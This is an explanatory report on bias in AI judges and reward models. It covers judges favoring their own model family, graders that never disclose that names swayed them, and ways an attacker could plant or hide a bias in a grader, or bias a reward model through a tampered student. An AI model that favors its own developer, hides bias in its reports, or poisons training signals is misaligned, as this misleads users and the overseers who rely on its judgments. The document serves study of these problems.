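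Most of this looks like a shortcut. All three agents picked the names of the more capable models more often, as a lazy human marker might. It is harder to say whether the graders also favor their own company's models. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate how good they expected each named model to be. For chat questions, each rated the rival company's big model higher but picked its own company's model more often, so expected ability doesn't explain the choice. For proofs, though, Claude's ratings matched its picks, so the gap between 37% and 26% could come entirely from Claude rating Claude Opus 3 as better at proofs.

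Favoritism is more plausible for Claude than for GPT-5.4, because Claude showed it in other tests, while GPT-5.4 had no consistent bias of this kind in them. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Opus 4.7 gave a probability 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on the wording, when the company was Anthropic than when it was another AI company.

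Another language model read the visible text from 1,500 runs and found none in which the grader acknowledged that the names might have affected its choices, so a user who relied on the written report would have had no warning. The check did not cover the graders' private reasoning or tool use, where some may have mentioned the names.

Telling the grader to be fair helped only partly. On the chat questions, the researchers told the agents to load "only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". That removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The stricter version works by keeping the names away from the grader, and a user can do that more reliably by deleting the column first. (Swapping names on fixed answers is also a useful way to audit a grader.)

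### Same-family preference, or better answers?

Removing model names from answers leaves their style intact, so a judge could still recognize its own model family. If a Qwen judge picks answers from Qwen models 62% of the time without seeing names, it may be biased toward its own family, but the raw percentage isn't enough to show this because Qwen's answers may really be better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated them with an experiment in which every judge compared answers from every family. They used four families of open-weights models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge scored its own answers, so any preference had to be for the family. The 194 prompts, six pairings of families, four judges and two orders of presentation produced 9,312 verdicts. If a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer got full support, and if the choice changed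 with the order, each answer got half.

Write P(j, c) for the average support that judge j gives to answers from family c. The obvious measure of bias for family f keeps the judge fixed and compares families:

naive score = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three families c

A better measure keeps the answers' family fixed and compares judges:

corrected score = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

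To see the difference, split each support figure into parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how far above or below average the judges collectively rate family c's answers, and γ_jc is the extra support that judge j gives them. With four families, the naive score is 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff) and the corrected score is 4/3 × γ_ff. The naive score therefore mixes quality with favoritism, and the corrected score removes the quality that all the judges recognize. The table shows both scores in percentage points, with small mismatches due to rounding.

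| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

After a correction for the other judges' ratings, the Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families by the same amount. The naive measure makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look perfectly fair because it doesn't account for the other judges also rating Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

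The average corrected score is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Families got an average of 55.1% from their own judges and 48.3% from the others, whereas neutral judges would give them 50%. So about 5 points come from the family's own judge and the rest from rival judges favoring their own families. An effect of this size can matter on a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking of chat models, the typical gap between neighboring models was 1.09 points, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

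The correction assumes that the four judges' shared opinion is a fair guide to quality. Awuni and colleagues tested this assumption on 248 comparisons on which two human annotators had agreed. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model hardly changed the family effect (the coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382). However, the annotators had agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labeled, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

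The judges may be responding to familiarity. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers added these probabilities to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

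The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any preference the judge might have had. Among verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, the family effect was 21.1 points, but some judges contributed a disproportionate share of these verdicts, so the figure isn't a better estimate. The effect also depends on which families take part, dropping from 6.7 to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

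### Stronger judges and medical answers

Awuni and colleagues tested fairly old, open-weights models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

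Their main measure again holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. It is the average rank an answer gets from the seven outside judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table gives results for four of the judges, along with two other measures.

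| Judge | Places gained from its own ranking | Extra points from its own scoring (0–5 scale) | Comparisons its answer wins in its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above those of nearly every competitor, but this does not by itself show bias, because the panel as a whole also ranked it first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below most of the others, but still higher than the outside judges did.

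A judge's scores and rankings can suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict judge marks every answer down, but its own a little less. An auditor who compared only raw scores would conclude that Terra was biased against itself, while a developer who used it to choose between answers would find it strongly biased in its own favor.

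Removing the rubric left the average bias about the same (+1.26 places, on a sample of 100 questions). Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 places on a sample of 200. Names had a clear effect in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, but all of their answers came from one model, so style could not give away the author. When the answers really come from different models, most of the bias apparently comes from the text itself, so hiding the names is still sensible but won't make a judge impartial.

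Judges in the study ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much a Claude judge favors a different Claude model. The study also doesn't show which judges are right. Comparing judges on the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but if GPT-5.6 Sol were more accurate on medicine than the other seven judges, its apparent bias could partly be good judgment. A comparison with doctors' own rankings would help, but the researchers have not finished it.

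### Judges that mark themselves down

The finding that all eight judges favored themselves may not hold for other models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday questions. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

They controlled for quality differently, by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answer with one from another model, in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus the share in which it consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own. For LongCat-Flash-Chat,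 from the Chinese company Meituan, this was 74.1% minus 43.4%, or +30.7 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, or −22.9 points.

Some of the negative results are weak evidence of modesty. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking picked their own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, but they also rarely chose consistently between two other models' answers. They are mainly inconsistent judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more consistent, so its result is better evidence.

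Still, a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge marks down answers because they are its own. The baseline adjusts for a judge's inconsistency but not for its preferences. A judge that prefers short answers but writes long ones would get a negative score even without recognizing its own text. The method also inherits any biases of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which decide which answers count as equal. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of the equal-or-unequal labels in a deliberately difficult sample, which is decent but leaves room for error. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a similar weakness, since it uses the verdicts of three other language models as its standard of quality.

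The results vary too much for a user to assume that a judge favors itself, or to guess by how much. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more. Asking the judge to make separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models where it was large.

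### Relatives outside the family

A family name also roughly predicts which models a judge will favor. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and the trained models pick up some of the writer's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much a judge favors a model trained on text from the judge or a related model. The score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 19.3% when the writer was a model derived from the judge, 8.9% when it was another model from the same series, and 2.8% when it was from the same family but a different series.

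A judge may favor a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's text, yet hardly favor a model with its own brand name. Somebody who picks a judge from a different family to avoid favoritism would miss this bias, and usually can't see the training data to check for it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at similar behavior, whatever its cause. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. The questions also had a multiple-choice version with known answers, so the researchers could compare the marks with each model's real accuracy. Judges were more generous to models that behaved like them. One plausible reason is that a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct, a problem that also limits what a panel of judges can achieve.

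### A safety benchmark that looked unaffected

Most of these studies concern helpfulness or general quality, but *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests safety verdicts. Its 500 prompts cover risks to children, such as an adult asking for help in winning a child's trust, or a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot. Three judges score each response from 1 to 5 for risk, and the benchmark combines their scores with weights of 70% for Claude Opus 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

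Anthropic's models had the two lowest failure rates. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0%. An Anthropic judge held 70% of the weight, so it is reasonable to suspect favoritism. But the researchers had chosen the weights to match the verdicts of parents and a clinical psychologist, and when they recalculated the failure rates with each judge alone, they saw no strong pattern of judges favoring their own family.

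A more careful analysis did find a bias in favor of models from the judge's own family. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how badly each model behaved, which is essentially the same correction that Awuni and colleagues made. When the judge and the response came from the same family, the log-odds of an "unacceptable" verdict fell by 0.350, which means the odds fell by about 30%. If an outside judge had a 30% chance of flagging a response, a judge from the same family would have a 23% chance. The plain failure rates had hidden this effect because the differences between models were much larger. Even after the adjustment, the odds of an unacceptable verdict were about six times as high for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Opus 4.6.

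The family effect therefore barely changes the ranking, and Claude Opus 4.6 still did relatively well when the researchers removed its own judge from the panel. But safety benchmarks are not only used for ranking. If a developer had promised to release a model only if it failed on fewer than 25% of prompts, the difference between 30% and 23% would determine whether it could release the model.

### Inherited or planted?

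An auditor who finds that a grader favors one company's answers can't tell from the size of the bias whether somebody planted it. In the medical study, self-preference ranged from +0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no reason to think anyone tampered with either. An attacker who added a full place to Qwen's self-preference would raise it to +1.32, close to the average for the group.

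The pattern of a bias is a better clue to whether someone planted it. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all 30 medical specialties, from +0.91 places in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, as one would expect from a general taste in writing. If a judge were fair in 29 specialties but gave its own company three extra places on questions about a single drug, such a taste would be a poor explanation. The pattern would not reveal an attacker who settled for a broad, modest bias, which would also be the easiest kind to pass off as natural.

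Comparing the grader with others built on the same base model can help locate the source of a bias. If they share the bias despite different preference data, it probably came from the base model, as the bias toward freedom or love did. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the bias got into the base model by accident or through poisoned public text.

Subtracting a measured bias, as OpenAI does for length, can work if nobody planted the bias. If an attacker did, the subtraction might remove only the part that the attacker didn't mind revealing.

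## How a grader's bias reaches the model it trains

A model trained on a grader's scores can pick up the grader's bias, whether or not anyone planted it. In the simplest case, the grader rewards something visible in the answers, such as a particular word, and the model learns to use that word more often. Models have also picked up a grader's preferences from scores on answers unrelated to those preferences, but only in small experiments and with small effects.

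### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's models accidentally picked up a visible bias. Starting with GPT-5.1, they added goblins, gremlins and other creatures to their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal favored creature words. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers.

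The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only there. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers containing the creatures went into later fine-tuning data, and models trained on that data mentioned the creatures even more. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and the model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

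Users noticed the goblins because they were odd. If a reward favored a brand name, that name could spread in the same way and attract much less attention.

### How a small bonus grows

Developers want a student to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the model they started with. A common way to express this is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, the probability the starting model gives to each possible response, and π is the policy after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far apart they are. It is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the responses y that the trained model writes. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

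At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

r(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] = constant

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

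Now suppose that a biased grader gives the same scores as an honest one, except that it adds a bonus δ to every response with a certain feature. Each of those responses gets an extra factor of exp(δ/β), and the others don't. Adding up the responses with the feature and dividing by the responses without it gives

odds of the feature with the biased grader = exp(δ / β) × odds with the honest grader

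Suppose 5% of the student's responses have the feature, and training with an honest grader would leave this share unchanged. The odds of a response having the feature are then 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies these odds by exp(δ/β) = exp(2), or about 7.4, raising them to 0.389. The share of responses with the feature therefore rises from 5% to 28% (0.389 / 1.389). The table gives other cases.

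| δ / β | Factor on the odds | Share after training, from 5% | Share after training, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 74.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 95.7% |

The effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to β, so even an extra 0.1 on a 10-point scale can change the student's behavior a lot. But a feature that the student never produces stays at zero, because zero odds times any factor are still zero. An attacker who wants the student to use a completely new phrase has to introduce it in some other way first.

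The calculation assumes, among other things, that the feature is unrelated to quality. If good answers tend to have the feature, even an unbiased grader will make it more common, and the bonus multiplies those already higher odds.

Another is that the rewards enter training at face value, whereas GRPO rescales them within each group of responses.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the best policy, but real training may stop well short of it or end up somewhere else. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies pass-or-fail rewards when the model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. When β is small enough, even a slight advantage in average reward outweighs any closeness to the starting model, and training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. If those outputs have the feature, its share could exceed the predicted share.

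The calculation covers only one round of training. If the developer then trains the resulting model for a second round with the same grader, the bonus multiplies the odds again. In the example, the share goes from 5% to 28% and then to 74%.

It is harder to show that this mechanism explains a particular habit in a released model. Several studies have found that some kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) become stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the preferences. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that this evidence is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both together. Controlled experiments can separate these causes.

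### A student that biases its own grader

A reward model can learn a bias from the student model it is meant to train. Developers often have the student write the answers that people or AI judges compare, then train the reward model on the results. Each comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. If the student's biased answers are also its better ones, the reward model may learn to reward the bias.

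In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a student like this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, about half of the student's answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The rest didn't use the word but told the user to do something harmful.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the student's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. When twenty people repeated the exercise on about 1,000 prompts, the figures were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%, so GPT-4.1 had not misjudged which answers were better.

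Hahm and colleagues tested what the reward model had learned from these pairs by giving it 1,000 new pairs of answers that were nearly identical, except that one repeatedly mentioned "AI". The reward model scored that answer higher in 76.9% of cases. This preference was the opposite of that of GPT-4.1, whose rankings the reward model had learned from. In a similar test, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word in 79.4% of cases.

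When the researchers used the reward model to train the student with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to about 100%. The formula above predicts this rise, because the word added an average of 0.61 points to the score in the matched pairs and β was only 0.001, which makes the factor on the odds extremely large. The share also reached about 100% with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the student on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In best-of-n selection, where the student writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the share rose from 20% with one answer to 60% with 16.

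### Why an unbiased grader didn't help

As a remedy, Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models that had never seen the student's answers. Best-of-n selection with any of the four still made the word "AI" more common, even though all of them usually preferred the answer without it in the matched pairs. The table compares the matched-test results with the average scores the same reward models gave the student's own answers.

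| Outside reward model | Prefers "AI" in matched pairs | Student's answers with "AI" | Student's answers without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

The answers in a matched pair are about equally good, so the test isolates the effect of the word "AI". In best-of-n selection, the reward model chooses among answers that the student wrote, and there the helpful answers contain the word and the harmful ones don't. Skywork-Reward scored answers with "AI" about 4.5 points lower in the matched pairs, but it scored the student's "AI" answers 31 points higher than the others because they were much better. Any grader that prefers helpful answers to harmful ones would also choose the answers with "AI".

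When a feature is related to quality, its odds can rise even if the reward model gives it no bonus, and here they rose despite a small penalty. An auditor who tested these four reward models on matched pairs would correctly find no bias toward "AI", but selecting answers with any of them would still raise the odds of "AI".

To separate the reward model's bias from the student's habit, the researchers ran further experiments with a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. They fine-tuned both on ordinary conversations, so that neither had a link between quality and "AI", then trained them with new reward models built from the biased preference pairs. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama, measured at the point in training where answer quality was highest. A biased reward model can therefore pass its bias to an ordinary student,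 but the effect was far smaller than the jump to 100%. The shares were also far from what the formula predicts, if the new reward models gave a bonus like the original one's.

When Hahm and colleagues mixed the biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5% share was enough to make best-of-16 selection favor "AI" about as strongly as the original dataset had.

In another version of the student, the biased answers were only slightly better than the rest, but best-of-16 selection still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share didn't rise when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Selection also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that women are superior to men, and arguments for keeping the AI running.

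Existing defences either failed to reduce the bias or lowered quality as well. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that share a starting model. The averaged model preferred "AI" in 96.8% of the matched pairs, an even stronger bias than before. Averaging kept the bias because all the reward models had learned it from the same data, unlike the backdoors that Tong and colleagues weakened by merging graders. InfoRM and RRM held the share of "AI" answers in PPO training to at most 59% and 67%, but the students they trained beat the original student in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with WARM.

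Repeating the process with new comparisons from the trained student also helped eventually. By the fifth round, the share of "AI" answers was growing much more slowly, but the student's quality was also improving much more slowly.

These experiments used a student built for the purpose, with an unusually strong link between a pointless word and good behavior. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. Even so, an attacker who can alter the student before its preference training may be able to bias the reward model without touching the grader or the labels.

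### Preferences that leave no visible trace

A reader can see the word "AI" in an answer, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that models can also acquire traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. They fine-tuned a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model with a favorite animal, and the student came to prefer that animal too. This is called subliminal learning. The teacher wrote the training data in these experiments, whereas a grader only scores what the student writes, so a grader has far less opportunity to pass on a trait.

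Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preference labels are enough to pass a judge's bias to a student model. They used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge had a system prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

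The researchers scored the lists from the judge's probabilities instead of having it write a verdict. For each list, they took the difference between its log probability with the animal prompt and its log probability with a neutral prompt. The list with the largest difference became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. They then trained the student in two ways, with DPO on the pairs and with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone.

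They also trained a second student with the labels reversed, and a control student with labels from a neutral judge. If the labels carry the judge's preference, the ordinary student should give the animal a higher probability than the control does, and the student with reversed labels should give it a lower one. The table shows how often each student's probability for the animal was higher than the control's, over 50 multiple-choice questions about the student's favorite animal. If the judge's preference had no effect, the figures should be around 50%.

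| Animal | DPO, ordinary labels | DPO, reversed labels | Fine-tuning, ordinary labels | Fine-tuning, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 66% | 28% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 98% | 22% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 72% | 18% |

The cat and lion results follow the expected pattern, but the panda preference barely transferred with DPO. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because all 50 questions are variations of one question and so aren't independent tests.

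With ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between the ordinary and reversed students grew for all three animals, which fits the claim in the paper's abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds of training. But with DPO, which had produced the strongest effects for cats and lions, the gap shrank for every animal in the second round.

Magistrali and colleagues also tested something closer to a normal judge, which saw two lists and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". When the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, the effect went the wrong way. The student with ordinary labels showed a stronger preference for the animal than the student with reversed labels on only 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the researchers also fine-tuned the judge to have the preference, the figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but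 only 2% for cats. So the clear results depend on reading exact probabilities from inside the judge and subtracting a neutral judge's, which an ordinary grading setup doesn't do.

### The same question with a full score

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the neutral judge and used GRPO to train students on one judge's complete score. The students were small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own starting model, given a favorite animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14, and the rules excluded any list that contained the animals' names. The reward was again a log-probability, measuring how likely the judge was to write the same list itself.

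A student trained this way changes for many reasons unrelated to animals, such as learning the list format. To isolate the judge's preference, Kim and Choi ran every experiment in pairs. Two students started with the same weights and the same prompts, but one had a judge that favored, say, elephants, and the other had a judge that favored tigers. They measured each student's preference as

B = average of [log P(elephant) − log P(tiger)]

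over 40 questions about favorite animals, where P is the probability that the student gives to each name. The transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes:

S = ½ × [change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge]

S can be positive even if the elephant judge's student didn't come to like elephants more. In one set of eight runs with sloths and lemurs, B fell by 0.594 with the sloth judge and by 0.772 with the lemur judge. Both students moved toward lemurs, but the sloth judge's student moved less, so S was +0.089. The students' shared movement is usually larger than the transfer, so a single run is almost useless without its partner.

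### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

The same weights produce a model's number lists and its opinions about animals, so making one list more likely can slightly change the other. For each list c, Kim and Choi estimated k(c), which measures how much making that list more likely also moves the student toward elephants. They also calculated d(c), half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for the list. These are the GRPO advantages. For the first step of training, to a good approximation,

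change in S ≈ η × sum over all lists of d(c) × k(c)

where η is the learning rate. Because d averages zero within each group of lists, the sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k, which is positive when they tend to be high for the same lists.

Suppose there are only two lists. The elephant judge's score is 0.2 higher than the tiger judge's for the first list and 0.2 lower for the second, so d is +0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. If k is +2 for the first list and −2 for the second, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and S rises. If the values of k are swapped, the sum is −0.4 and the preference moves in the wrong direction. If both lists have the same k, the sum is zero. The differences between the judges' scores are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the student's response.

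Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a preference can fail to get through at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Result in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judges score the same lists differently because of their animals | Present in 45 of 46 combinations |
| Absorption | The difference favors lists that move the student toward the judge's animal | Strong in some combinations, near zero or negative in others |
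| Transfer | The small pushes add up over 80 training steps | Established in 18 of 46 |
| Behavior | The student gives different answers | Sampled answers changed in 2 of the 12 combinations tested |

The judges gave higher scores to invented words with letters from the name of the animal in their prompt. In the number lists, they gave higher scores to larger or smaller numbers, a pattern unrelated to the real animals' sizes. Changing "You love elephants" to "You hate elephants" in the judge's prompt left much of this pattern in place, so the scores seem to depend more on which animal the prompt mentions than on the attitude it expresses.

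### What the 48 combinations showed

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 test conditions. They excluded two because the untrained student broke the list rules more than half the time. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. In 17 of them, the transfer was statistically significant at a 5% false-discovery rate, so no more than about one in twenty such findings should be false. An 18th narrowly missed that standard but passed the study's looser 10% threshold. In all 18, the student shifted toward the judge's preference, and six of the 18 used only number lists.

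In one of the 18 results, where the animals were the warbler and the slug, the secrecy wasn't perfect. Words such as "squishy" and "slithery" appeared in 13–18% of the student's early lists. The other 17 results do not depend on this one.

The effects were small. S averaged 0.035 across the 18 combinations, which means the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed between the two students by a factor of exp(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gave both names the same probability, the other would favor the judge's animal by about 52 to 48. By comparison, the visible bonus in the worked example multiplied the odds by 7.4.

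A difference of 1.07 rarely showed in the students' answers. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations, the choice of animal shifted in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 tests, and one of the two combinations isn't among the 18 with established transfer.

To check that the transfer came from the judges' preferences, the researchers scored every list with both judges and split the reward into two parts:

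r = c + α × s

Here c is the average of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between the score from the student's own judge and the score from the other judge. Setting α = 1 gives the normal reward, and setting α = 0 removes the difference between the judges from the reward. With α = 0, S fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from +0.089 to +0.004 in another, although the students changed about as much overall as before.

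This rules out some other difference between the paired runs as the cause of the transfer. But two students with identical rewards should end up the same on average, so the transfer was expected to disappear. The evidence would have been stronger if doubling the difference between the judges had doubled the transfer. With α = 2, S rose to +0.118 in the first combination and fell to +0.045 in the second, and neither change was statistically clear.

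The study also shows that a judge can have a preference without passing it on. Kim and Choi fine-tuned new judges on comparisons that always named both animals, so the judges saw the same words and differed only in which animal they preferred. In the three combinations they tested, these judges no longer produced positive transfer. This suggests that the students in those cases had picked up a side effect of how the researchers created the preference.

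Longer training didn't necessarily strengthen the effect either. When the researchers trained one combination for 160 steps instead of 80, S peaked at about +0.100 near step 48, then fell to +0.018.

The transfer seems to depend on how the judge ranks the lists, because replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks made no detectable difference. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 would give many answers the same score and lose much of that order. It would probably pass on less, but Kim and Choi didn't test one.

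### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A slight preference for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges prompted to love being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The three pairs, two students and two kinds of list made 12 combinations, each with 40 pairs of runs. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers, and the rules excluded both adjectives in each pair.

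At the end of training, transfer was statistically clear in six combinations, four in the judge's direction and two in the opposite direction. A judge that favored persuasive answers could therefore make the student less likely to call itself persuasive. Transfer was most consistent for harshness when the Qwen student wrote invented words, averaging 0.95 times the standard deviation between pairs of runs. That figure measures how reliably the effect appeared, not how harsh the student became.

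The paper concludes that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers. These answers are the student's descriptions of itself, such as whether it would complete "I am" with "harsh" or "gentle", which the researchers calculated from probabilities. The implied choice moved in the judge's direction in three combinations, all with the Qwen student, and by at most 1 percentage point. The researchers did not test whether the student was any ruder to users. The paired judges' prompts also contained different adjectives, so the side effects of wording seen in the animal experiments could have contributed here too.

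Developers may find it useful that absorption can be measured before training, from the judge's scores and the student's weights. The three combinations where the judge's scores were least aligned with the student's response showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine all started in the direction the alignment predicted. Two of those nine later reversed, so the measurement doesn't reliably predict where a student will end up.

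### Judges that are not copies of the student

In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own starting model. Kim and Choi then had a Qwen judge score the Llama student and a Llama judge score the Qwen student, and kept everything else the same. None of the 46 combinations showed established transfer. The average S, weighted by precision, was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for the students' own judges. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect up to about a third as large as the original.

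A further experiment used two larger judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, on eight combinations where transfer had been established. None of the 16 tests established transfer again. On the same runs, the average S was 0.041 with the students' own judges, −0.007 with the 8B judge from the student's own family and 0.012 with the 8B judge from the other family. Using a judge from the student's own family was therefore not enough to reproduce the effect.

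The new judges' scores still reflected the preferences but favored different lists. The pattern that the preference created in another judge's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the pattern from the student's own judge, so it rarely favored the lists that would have moved the student. The exception was the invented words, where every judge tended to favor letters from its animal's name. For the Qwen student, this shared tendency predicted which combinations would show slightly more transfer from the Llama judge, although the effects were too small to establish in any single combination.

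On this evidence, subliminal transmission is mainly a risk for developers who grade a model with a copy of itself. Using a different judge reduces that risk, but it doesn't protect against a visible bias, such as a bonus for long answers or a brand name. The odds formula uses only the scores, so the same bonus has the same effect whichever model family the judge comes from.

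## Checking a grader against trusted labels

The most direct way to check a grader is to compare its verdicts with trusted labels, which come from a source independent of the grader. The source is usually careful human review, although for some tasks a mechanical check, such as running a program, can provide the label. Trusted labels are expensive, so a developer may have a few hundred of them and a few hundred thousand AI verdicts. A few hundred labels are often enough to estimate how much the grader distorts an overall result, but they will probably miss rare errors.

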